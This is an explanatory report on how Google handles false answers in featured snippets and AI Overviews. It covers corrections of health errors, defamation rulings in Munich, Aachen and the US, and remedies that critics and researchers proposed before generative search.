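### Does the consensus rule apply to AI Overviews?

Google has not made clear whether the consensus rule applies to AI Overviews. In March 2025 it wrote that AI Overviews follow its overall content policies for Search and "some of our unique policies for Search features like featured snippets and autocomplete". The examples it gave were rules about explicit or graphic content and content that could cause real-world harm.

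Google's overall policies apply to AI Overviews and deal with matters such as child sexual abuse imagery, private personal information, spam and legal removals, but they do not require answers to be accurate. A separate set of policies for search features bans content that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Google lists panels, carousels and results read aloud among the features covered, but does not name AI Overviews. An overview could count as a panel. The omission may also be an oversight, as the latest dated entry in the policies is from February 2024, three months before AI Overviews launched in the US.

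Google says it has stricter rules for search features because their appearance might make people think they are more credible than ordinary results. That reason applies to AI Overviews at least as much as to featured snippets. If the consensus rule covers only featured snippets, Google could remove a snippet for contradicting historians and keep an AI Overview that makes the same claim.

Google has been clearer about attempts to manipulate overviews. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reported that Google had extended its spam policies to attempts to influence AI answers, and that it may act against the sites responsible. The policy is the nearest published equivalent to banning a site from featured snippets, but it covers deception and would not apply to an honest page that the model misread.

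### The liver-test answers of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented correction of an AI Overview began in early 2025, when the British Liver Trust, a charity, found that the answer to "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" gave figures that were accurate only for adult men. Three of the four sources were American and one was Indian, and the charity warned that normal ranges could differ from British standards by up to a factor of ten. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reassuring range could lead them to skip a follow-up appointment. About 20% of people with results outside the range have healthy livers and might worry unnecessarily.

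The Patient Information Forum's report of May 2025 included the liver answer and an overview with advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was the opposite of its own advice, because many patients need such foods to keep up their weight for treatment. The forum presented the report to Google in July 2025.

In early January 2026, the *Guardian* published an investigation that included both answers. On 11 January it reported that Google had removed the overviews for two queries, the one about liver blood tests and "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported that two days later both queries returned short excerpts from ordinary search results instead of an overview. The charity, the British Liver Trust (2026), said Google had "adjusted" its summaries.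 For these two queries, at least, Google had withdrawn the answer without showing a better one.

Reworded queries could still bring up AI overviews after Google removed them for specific searches. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that overviews continued to appear for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing these. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) likewise concluded that the removals covered specific phrases and left other health searches unchanged. On 29 January the British Liver Trust was still warning that a different wording might bring up a misleading overview. Google's help page advises people to try several versions of a question, which could lead them from a blocked wording to one that still gave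 the faulty answer.

Google did not accept that most of the examples were wrong, saying that its clinicians had found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances and that high-quality websites supported it. For the liver ranges, Google and the charity could both be right about the facts. A range that is correct for adult men can come from a reputable page and contradict no medical consensus, yet mislead a woman who compares her own result with it. Neither a rule against contradicting expert consensus nor a check that sources support the claims would catch that error. But the advice on pancreatic cancer would clearly break the consensus rule if the rule applied. News reports named only the two liver queries as removed, and Google told The Independent that it does not comment on individual removals.

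### When no page contains the mistake

Anyone who followed the link under the snippet about Klan presidents would have found the same false list on Trent Online. Errors in both snippets and AI Overviews are a little harder to trace and correct when websites copy from each other. The health company Bupa found that an AI Overview cited a dental practice that had copied one of Bupa's articles. If Bupa had corrected the original, the old text would have stayed on the practice's site.

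Some errors in AI overviews can't be traced to a source. According to one overview, the Lullaby Trust, a charity that works to prevent sudden infant death, had collaborated with the company Purflo on a baby bed. The charity had never worked with Purflo, and some of Purflo's products go against its advice on safe sleep. It searched its own website, Purflo's and the rest of the web but didn't find the claim. The model may have connected two names that appear on pages about babies' beds. If so, every source page could be accurate, and no publisher could correct the overview by editing a page.

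The MS Society worked around this by publishing a page that answered the exact question, after which the overview was correct. The page probably helped by giving Google's system a close match from a reliable source, but the charity cannot be sure it caused the change, since overviews also change by themselves. The Patient Information Forum's report argued that charities lack the staff to keep finding and correcting Google's mistakes in this way. They would have to anticipate each misunderstanding and write a page for it.

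Confirming that a repair has worked is also hard, because an error that appears only occasionally may not show up when someone checks. Even if the same search is repeated many times without an error, that tests only one wording of the question.

### Speed and the public record

The known cases do not show that Google has become consistently faster or slower at making repairs:

| Answer | Who drew attention to it | What happened | Time taken |
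|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet on a gun control bill, 2016 | Ev Williams | The snippet changed | Hours |
| Snippet on MSG, 2017 | A reporter | The snippet disappeared | Within five days |
| Snippet calling Obama king, 2014 | Search Engine Land | The source changed but the claim stayed | Still wrong after more than two years |
| Overview on glue and pizza, 2024 | Social media users | Google blocked it, but a new wording brought it back in June | Days for the first repair |
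| Overviews on liver tests, 2025 | Charities, then the *Guardian* | Google blocked two wordings | About six months after charities told Google, nine days after the *Guardian*'s first report |

These cases became known because someone wrote about them, so they are weak evidence of how Google handles an ordinary complaint. The liver case is the most informative because Google heard about the same answer twice, first from charities and then from a national newspaper. Google has not explained why it acted when it did, but the timing strongly suggests that publicity mattered more than the charities' original warning.

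When Google removes search results for legal reasons, it reports the removals to the Lumen Database, a public archive, where possible, and publishes some details in its Transparency Report. Court cases also leave a record, such as the German case described in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026). Google mentions no similar archive in its policies for answers removed because they were wrong, so a deleted overview may survive only in a screenshot. Google kept no such public archive in the snippet era either, but a deleted snippet's source page usually stayed online, so researchers could at least see what Google had quoted.

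Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and the person has no channel for reporting it. Google's feedback form is only a partial exception, because complaints about answers go to Google. Some outside records do exist, such as the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry dated 2 January in a public log of AI incidents. But the entry is based on a news article, so it depended on journalists finding the story, and its summary is AI-generated.

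British health organisations have asked the government in an open letter for safety standards and proper monitoring of how AI-generated information affects patients. Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, joined the letter in November. The Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* put the number of signatories at 115.

Google's two help pages on reporting answers don't mention notifying people who have already seen a wrong answer. Google separates feedback from users' accounts before its reviewers see it, which protects privacy but leaves reviewers with no obvious way to contact anyone. A patient who compared a blood test with the wrong range in 2025 would have learned of the error only by searching again or reading about it in the news.

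## Who is legally responsible for a false answer

Google can reject a complaint sent through its feedback form, but it has to obey a court. Most cases so far concern answers that damaged someone's reputation. Google's liability depends largely on whether it wrote the false words or only displayed someone else's.

### Displaying other people's words

In March 2017, when Google faced questions about the snippet that accused Obama of planning a coup, it replied that featured snippets are matched to queries automatically and that their content comes from third-party sites. This was a strong legal position but an incomplete explanation of the mistake, since Google's software had chosen the passage and put it at the top of the page.

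A newspaper that reprints a libel is normally as liable as the person who wrote it. But in the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating online services as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection does not cover information that the service itself created or developed, "in whole or in part".

A federal appeals court applied this rule to an ordinary search snippet in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A man searched for his own name and found a result that put the words "indecency with a child" just before the title of a lawsuit he had filed. The source page listed two unrelated Texas cases one after the other, and Google's snippet joined the end of one to the start of the next with an ellipsis. The court ruled for Google, holding that neither shortening the text nor leaving the result up after he complained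 made Google its creator.

European protection depends more on what the company knows. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the e-commerce directive before it, a company that hosts other people's material is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act promptly once it learns of it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used similar reasoning for search engines in 2018. It held that nobody could sensibly use the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence. A search engine therefore had to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation.

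### The Munich judgment of 2026

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete suggested this combination of terms. According to the overview, the publisher was known for dubious practices, trapped people in subscriptions and often changed its name to avoid recognition. It advised readers not to pay. Six days later, the same search produced a different overview, which also mentioned unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages.

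The publisher and a subsidiary went to the regional court in Munich. Its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), became widely known in June. The overviews had linked the two publishers to other companies. According to a sworn statement that Google did not rebut, the publishers had no connection to those companies. The first source the overviews listed was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

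The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. In court, Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying third-party information, and that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation.

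The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. The software had arranged the answer under its own headings, confirmed the accusation with a "Yes" and, most importantly, added connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court saw no reason to extend the 2018 protection to them, because people can find their way around the internet without AI Overviews, and because Google can compare its own summary with the few pages behind it, even though it cannot investigate whether every page in its index is true.

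Google also relied on a 2013 ruling about autocomplete, but the Munich court pointed out that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview gives an answer.

| What the user sees | Ruling | When Google has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | Federal Court of Justice, 2018 | After a specific complaint about an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete suggestions | Federal Court of Justice, 2013 | Once it learns of a possible violation |
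| AI Overviews | Munich, 2026 | At the latest after a complaint, even if the violation is not obvious |

"At the latest" reflects that the judgment leaves open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. The court was open to the view that Google need not, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice.

The invented connection is the easier part of the case. Google also submitted real customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court ruled that Google had adopted such complaints by rewording them and therefore had to show that they were true. A few reviews by unknown users were not enough to show this. On this reasoning, even a fairly faithful summary of bad reviews could break the law, although the site that hosts the reviews would usually not be liable until somebody complained. An appeal court could reject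 this reasoning and still hold Google responsible for connections that its software made up.

The publishers obtained an interim injunction, not damages. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the banned claims, and the court refused to limit the order to Germany. The publishers lost on two points. One concerned the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, which the court said was in neither overview. The court apparently overlooked a sentence, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

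Google told Xpert.Digital that it would appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). It said the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general.

### How a doctor acquired another man's conviction

In August 2026 a German doctor who had recently left a post as professor and head physician at a university hospital learned from a colleague about an answer in Google's AI Mode. A search for the doctor's name with the German word for release from duties returned an answer describing a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. All of it concerned a different former professor, according to Pfitzer (2026) in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*.

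The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not change that. On 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's warning, the regional court in Aachen banned three versions of the text. The Aachen court followed the Munich court in treating AI answers as new statements that Google can check. It also relied on Google's refusal to act after learning of the error.

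Pfitzer's account does not explain how the software confused the two professors, but software can make such a mistake even when its sources are accurate. Suppose a user searches for a doctor by name. One page says the doctor is a former professor. German crime reports often leave out names, so a news report says only that "a former professor" was convicted. The software could combine the two and write that the doctor was convicted. If 50 people fit the report's description, the report alone gives a 1 in 50 chance that it means this doctor, but the generated sentence leaves out that uncertainty.

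*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this "entity conflation". A person's work can be enough to cause it, as when AI named a Sydney illustrator as the alleged murderer in a case the illustrator had drawn (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). The illustrator's name did belong on a page with the crime, but as the name of the artist.

The *O'Kroley* snippet created a similar false impression from two true records. But it had an ellipsis where Google had cut the text, and anyone who opened the page could see that the records came from two separate cases.

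The Aachen court suggested that Google could have found the mistake by giving its own AI the doctor's objections. This test is unreliable, because a model may accept a false objection as readily as a true one. The Munich court proposed comparing the answer with its sources, which is a better test as long as it includes checking whom each fact is about.

### Defamation suits in the United States

The best-known American case over an AI Overview comes from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor with about 200 employees. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The company and four of its officers sued Google in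 March 2025. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that, as in Munich, the complaint says none of the linked sites contained the accusation.

Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked the court to send it back to state court. That request was still pending when Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* described the case. Unlike many defamation plaintiffs, Wolf River has customers who can testify that they read the answer, believed it and took their business elsewhere.

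One case about a chatbot gives some idea of how American judges may approach AI Overviews. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon worked out that this answer was false. The host could not prove that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

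Google did less well in Delaware in July 2026, when a judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit alleging that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, falsely accused him of serious crimes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that the judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot itself. The judge declined to dismiss that theory before any evidence had been submitted. Like the Aachen court's test, the theory deserves scepticism because a model's account of its own programming may itself be made up.

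US courts do not yet appear to have decided whether Section 230 covers an AI Overview. The statute's wording favours plaintiffs, because Google is responsible at least "in part" for sentences its model composes. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text could go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or "digesting" other people's content, and so fall outside the protection. Google could reply that an overview is a digest of other people's content. That argument would be much stronger for a close paraphrase than for an accusation that appears on none of the cited pages.

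Even without Section 230, American plaintiffs have more to prove than the Munich publishers did. A private person generally has to show that the defendant was at least negligent, and a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding the company at fault. American plaintiffs may win far more money, though usually after a longer wait.

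### Author or summariser?

One argument for holding Google responsible is that Google chose to offer the feature and only Google can change how it works. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) compares the rewriting in an overview to the editorial discretion behind a newspaper article. The Munich court also reasoned that if the overview did not count as Google's statement, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the accusation.

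Google's best argument is that an overview is visibly a summary, with an AI label and links that let readers compare it with the sources. Google told the Munich court that users know not to trust AI text blindly. A company that could be sued over every faulty sentence might also stop summarising anything negative about a named business, including accurate warnings about fraud.

The court rejected the argument about links by comparing overviews with newspaper front pages. German law lets people sue over a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court also said an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. The evidence on user behaviour supports the court, since users open a cited source in only about one visit in a hundred. The Georgia court gave warnings more weight, but the journalist in that case had disbelieved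 the answer, while Wolf River's former customers say they believed the answers they saw.

The worry about excessive caution is better founded. Suppose that overviews about a company's conduct are right 97% of the time, and that a false accusation does 50 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Under the earlier decision rule, an overview must then have at least a 50/51 chance of being right, or about 98%, so Google should show only links. Google has little financial reason to do this without liability, because most of the harm falls on the accused company. Liability makes Google pay for the harm, but Google still receives only part of the benefit of a correct fraud warning, so it may hold back too often. Google said at the Munich hearing that liability might make AI search unworkable, but it offered no evidence.

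The two positions are closer than they look. A rule that made Google legally responsible for what its model added, and for anything Google left up after a reasoned complaint, would have covered both German cases and still allowed honest summaries of disputed reviews.

### What liability adds, and whom it leaves out

Google had stopped showing the disputed overviews by the time of the Munich hearing and argued that no order was necessary. The court disagreed, because Google had signed no binding promise and could not rule out that its software would produce the same claims again. LG Berlin II (2026), a ruling in a trademark case, likewise records that users cannot reliably reproduce Google's AI answers. An injunction makes Google bear the risk of a recurrence, so the publishers no longer depend on its goodwill.

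Defamation law protects only people who discover the error and can pay a lawyer. It also does not cover most mistakes in AI Overviews, because they defame nobody. For example, a wrong range for a liver test harms the patient who relies on it but does not damage anyone's reputation.

Other areas of law have helped little so far. In September 2025 a court in Frankfurt dismissed a competition claim by plastic surgeons over a medical AI Overview, finding it "ultimately not false" when read in full. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges thought an incorrect overview could break competition law. But such a claim protects rival providers of information and would benefit patients only indirectly. Lawsuits by consumer associations may help more. One association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has sued a beauty clinic over statements by the chatbot on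 its website.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the customer had bought a ticket from the airline. Google Search is free, so its users have no comparable purchase to rely on.

Older cases about bad advice in print are discouraging for people who sue. In 1991 an American appeals court held that the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms had no duty to check its contents, and ruled against two people who had become critically ill after using it to decide which mushrooms to eat. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to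 five minutes. A company whose own software writes the advice might fare worse than either publisher. But a patient who sued over the liver range would still have to prove that she had seen the overview, relied on it and been harmed as a result.

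## Remedies proposed before generative search, and what became of them

Anyone who sues Google for negligence over an AI Overview must show that the company took too little care, which depends partly on what it could have foreseen. By early 2023, critics had spent six years proposing ways to make answer boxes safer, and researchers, some of them at Google, had described what might go wrong if language models wrote the answers.

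### Sullivan's options from 2017

The simplest remedy was to stop showing featured snippets. Sullivan considered this in his 2017 article for Search Engine Land but thought Google was unlikely to do it, because spoken answers gave it an advantage over Amazon. When he once asked his Google Home whether his guinea pig could eat grapes, it answered immediately. Amazon's speaker relied on databases and vetted sources, so it was less prone to bad answers but could help with fewer questions. Sullivan predicted Google would tolerate occasional bad publicity to keep its lead.

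He also suggested milder changes, such as keeping direct answers for spoken questions and dropping the box for typed ones. People at a screen would then have to compare ten results themselves, which would take longer. Listeners, who are least able to check an answer, would still get direct answers.

A 2022 experiment by Bink and colleagues on medical questions gives some idea of what typed searches would lose without snippets. Participants were right 65.6% of the time after seeing a page without a snippet, 75.0% after a correct snippet and 32.3% after a wrong one. By those figures, a snippet helps on average if it is right more than (65.6 − 32.3)/(75.0 − 32.3), or about 78%, of the time. The threshold falls to 58% after allowing for differences in how the groups started. Featured snippets probably did better than that on everyday facts, so removing them all would have left people slightly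 worse informed on average. However, the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, and participants could not open the pages, which made the ordinary results less useful than in real life.

Microsoft came closer to this remedy than Google did, since it first put its AI answers in a chat mode that Bing users could ignore. Google's AI answers were opt-in until 2024, when Google added them to the main results page for typed queries with no way to turn them off. Users might not have missed them much, since people in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment were just as satisfied with Google when the AI answers were hidden.

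For spoken questions, Sullivan suggested using only vetted websites, as Google News did, or sites that an automatic check rated as authoritative enough. But the best page on guinea pigs and grapes may be on a small site that nobody has vetted. Suppose an assistant that uses the whole web answers 80 of every 100 questions and gets 95% of those right, while one limited to vetted sites answers 30 and gets 99% right. The first gives 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and the second gives about 30 right answers and almost no wrong ones. By the earlier decision rule, vetting is better only if a wrong answer does at least 12.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the first assistant were right only 85% of the time on medical questions, that threshold would fall to about 3.3, so vetting would make more sense for medicine than for pet food.

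Google did something similar without a closed list. In *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023), it promised stronger support from reliable sources for Search Generative Experience (SGE) answers on health, finance and civic information. Bing Chat drew on general web results. Xu and colleagues found strong support for health claims in 2026, which is encouraging, though stricter sourcing may not be the only reason.

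Finally, Sullivan suggested that Google Home say "Here's our best guess" or "We're not sure if this is correct" before naming its source. This would be easy to add, but listeners couldn't tell which answers to doubt if every answer carried a warning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If the system marked only the 100 answers it rated least likely to be correct, and those included half of the mistakes, a marked answer would be wrong 25% of the time and an unmarked one less than 3% of the time.

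Google chose general warnings. It warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes", and it designed SGE to add disclaimers to health answers. Neither AI Overviews nor Bing Chat marked individual sentences as more or less certain. In later experiments, such marks reduced over-reliance on wrong answers, while a general explanation of AI search did not change trust on average.

### Caulfield's librarian

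In his March 2017 post *Google Should Be a Librarian, not a Family Feud Contestant*, Caulfield called on Google to change how it chose its answers. In an evening of searching, he had found snippets claiming that President Obama's daughter Sasha was adopted, that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot John F. Kennedy and that genetically modified food makes people sick. Contestants on *Family Feud*, an American game show, win by guessing what most people said in a survey, whether or not it is true. Caulfield thought Google was treating web pages much like those survey answers.

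Caulfield defined a fact as something generally not disputed by people who are in a position to know and can be relied on to tell the truth. Applied to answer boxes, this would mean identifying the experts on a subject, checking whether they agree and showing nothing if they don't. The snippet on genetically modified food came from an author with no scientific background. Caulfield wrote that a good librarian would have handed over a report by the US National Academies, which had found no evidence of a higher risk to health but warned that effects can take time to develop.

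But many everyday questions have no such report. A librarian would often have to say that there is no reliable answer to them. Whether that response counts as a failure affects which system looks best. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) tested search engines, language models and AI Overviews on yes-or-no questions taken from search logs. The ranking of the systems changed when the researchers counted uncertain answers and failures to decide as errors.

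The same study found that all three kinds of system did better when the right answer was yes than when it was no. The researchers suggest that web pages are more likely to support a claim than to contradict it. A question such as whether genetically modified food makes people sick is therefore hard for a search engine, because the evidence is mostly studies that looked for harm and did not find it.

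A reader commenting on Caulfield's post suggested making more use of the Knowledge Graph. This database was reliable partly because it covered little. Its panel correctly listed Sasha Obama's parents, but disappeared when the reader asked for her "biological parents".

Google moved towards Caulfield's position. It gave authority more weight after 2017, and by October 2022 it had its consensus rule for snippets. Venkatachary wrote in May 2023 that SGE followed some of the snippet policies, and said these covered content "contradictory of consensus on public interest topics". Google left consensus out of its examples in March 2025, perhaps only to shorten the list, but Venkatachary's wording shows that Google considered the rule relevant to AI-written answers a year before the US launch.

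### What search researchers warned

Martin Potthast, a computer scientist at Leipzig University, wrote in *Conversational Search* (2020), a report from a research seminar, that direct answers are fast and convenient but risk error and leave people with fewer possibilities to consider. He added that their convenience "apparently outweighs their risks". Potthast, Hagen and Stein developed the argument in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), which describes how search engines went from listing sources to recommending one, and then to extracting the answer from it. They presented this as a trade-off for both users and developers, and did not claim that better software would remove it.

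Showing several answers might restore some of the lost choice. Google said in 2018 that it was exploring this for contradictory snippets, and in 2020 Wu, Sanderson and colleagues used eye tracking to study a similar display in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*. An AI Overview can describe several views in one text, but that doesn't guarantee a wide range of sources. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did. It also noted that users of language models are less likely to see which sources a reply came from.

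In *Rethinking Search*, Google researchers Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing a search engine's index with a single model that would answer like an expert and cite its evidence. They wrote that existing models were "prone to hallucinating" and could not justify their statements by pointing to documents. A disclaimer on the first page described the paper as a research proposal, not a plan for any Google product.

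In *Situating Search* (2022), Shah and Bender objected to the goal as well as the technology, and saw featured snippets as an early step toward that goal. In 2021, Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which around 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender argued that a system should challenge the premise of such a question, because answering it implicitly accepts the premise.

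They expected a conversational system to make three problems worse. Its answers would seem final, it would hide the range of sources behind them, and some of its text would be untrue. For example, an American might ask for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that the right number depends on their hospital or insurance plan. A list of results shows the names of different health providers, which might alert the user to this. A language model might give one number and leave out who is allowed to call it.

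Shah and Bender also wrote that language models do not reason, and that they get arithmetic right only by happening to produce suitable text. That part of their argument has held up poorly, since models now solve advanced mathematical problems. A more capable model could also mention the insurance condition, but the user would still need to see who supplied the number.

At a minimum, Shah and Bender wanted companies to disclose their systems' limits, sources, training data, commercial pressures and biases, and to offer redress when people found harmful bias. In the longer term, they wanted search tools that help people browse, compare and learn, and that avoid taking passages out of context. All of this requires more effort from users, and the main appeal of a direct answer is that it saves effort. Shah and Bender accepted that a direct answer can be useful when someone knows exactly what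 they are looking for.

Google and Microsoft both adopted the most visible part of this advice by linking to sources. In August 2023, Google announced in *3 new things you can do with generative AI in Search* that the links in SGE now had publication dates. Google also kept its index and ranking systems, a more cautious design than Metzler and colleagues had proposed. But links help only when people open them, which they do in about one visit in a hundred. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a comparison of five search systems, still concluded that companies need to be more open about how they construct AI answers and which sources they favour.

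### What Google tested before the US launch

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google employees asked whether their company had missed an opportunity. According to Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but would suffer more from mistakes, because people have to trust its answers. Entrepreneur reported that Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said Google had to act more conservatively than a small start-up.

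The pressure increased in February 2023, when Microsoft launched its chat version of Bing. Google demonstrated its chatbot Bard the same month, and Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Mollman (2023) reported that Google's employees wanted to know its plan for AI and search. By June, Fortune (2023) described Google as worried about its dominance of search, although Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, had told staff that generative AI "won't fully solve" its search problems.

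Google still introduced AI-written answers cautiously. Its *Supercharging Search with generative AI* announced the Search Generative Experience (SGE) in May 2023 as an experiment for people in the United States who signed up. SMU Libraries in Singapore found that SGE often gave no answer, whereas Bing Chat almost always gave one. In Search Engine Land's *Test driving Google's Search Generative Experience*, the query "What are the best investment strategies for 2023?" returned only ordinary results. For "Was Adolf Hitler a great man?", SGE seemed to start writing an answer and then stopped. The reviewer concluded that Google was filtering at two stages rather than checking only the query.

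Venkatachary reported that, in Google's testing, models made more mistakes when they had more freedom to write in a natural, conversational style. Human evaluators trusted such answers more and caught fewer of the errors. Google could not have learned this from snippets. Google limited the conversational style because of these results, which also suggest that human ratings, one of its main checks on quality, were least reliable when the writing was smooth.

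The same document described several risks and safeguards that mattered later:

| What Google wrote in May 2023 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| SGE aims to show no answer for data voids | An AI Overview answered the question about eating rocks in May 2024 |
| SGE sometimes misreads a page in a way that changes the meaning | Google admitted the same fault in a small number of AI Overviews in May 2024 |
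| Answers may appear to contradict other features, such as featured snippets | Hu and colleagues found inconsistencies in about a third of pairs on pregnancy and baby care in 2025 |
| Health answers carry a disclaimer telling people to consult professionals | In the same audit, 11% of overviews advised this |

Google's red-teaming and its tests on live traffic before the US launch did not prevent the errors of May 2024. Google later wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". This is a fair point, because a test of 100,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of finding a kind of failure that affects one query in a million, while a billion searches will produce it about 1,000 times.

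Google knew to expect strange queries. It had written in April 2017 that 15% of each day's searches were new, which at Sullivan's figure of 5 billion searches a day meant 750 million new queries daily. Testers could not have covered every strange query or predicted the exact question about rocks, but they could have written hundreds of absurd questions about food and checked whether the system declined to answer. Google has not published its test questions, so it may have done this and still missed the problem.

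### Was the launch reasonable at the time?

Critics had made many predictions about search, and in hindsight it is easy to pick out the ones that came true. A fairer test is whether Google had identified a problem in writing before the launch, as it had with data voids and misread pages. Its 2023 list of known limitations did not mention jokes or sarcasm, so the objection about hindsight is stronger for the glue answer. Google should have known from the Monty Python snippet that its systems could take a joke seriously, but Sullivan, Caulfield, and Shah and Bender had not predicted that a forum joke would turn up among ordinary cooking tips.

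Google's defenders can also argue that viral mistakes are not a representative sample. A spokesperson said the errors came from "generally very uncommon queries". Platformer agreed that few people ask about cooking spaghetti with gasoline, but pointed out that questions about US presidents' religion or getting cheese to stick to pizza are ordinary. Viral cases cannot show how often AI Overviews are wrong, but they can show that a particular safeguard failed. The rocks answer, for example, showed that the rule on data voids had failed.

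Google reported in its May 2024 post that people with AI Overviews were more satisfied with their results and asked longer, more complex questions. According to Search Engine Land, Reid later argued that overviews help people find the right page, so fewer people open a page and immediately leave it. But answering some questions well does not justify answering all of them. Platformer suggested that Google could have started with a few narrow categories. That would have kept many of the benefits while Google learned where the system failed. However, Google would have taken longer to discover rare errors in other categories, and some users might have gone to ChatGPT or Bing.

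Competition probably made that delay harder to accept. In June 2024, Reid told staff that Google should take risks "thoughtfully" but also "act with urgency", and that testing "won't always find everything", according to a CNBC report carried by EMEA Tribune. Sullivan had predicted something close to this seven years earlier. Still, Google launched in the US more than a year after Microsoft, so competition did not make it abandon testing.

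Google carried over several safeguards from its earlier search features, including human raters, policies for snippets and helpline information for people at risk of self-harm, but its standard for leading questions seems to have slipped. *Where Do Queries Come From?* (Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) called for search engines to give accurate and consistent results however people frame their queries. Google had taken the same view of its snippets about reptiles in 2018. But in its March 2025 description of AI Mode, Google warned that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" might get different answers, because its systems try to respond to what a person is looking for.
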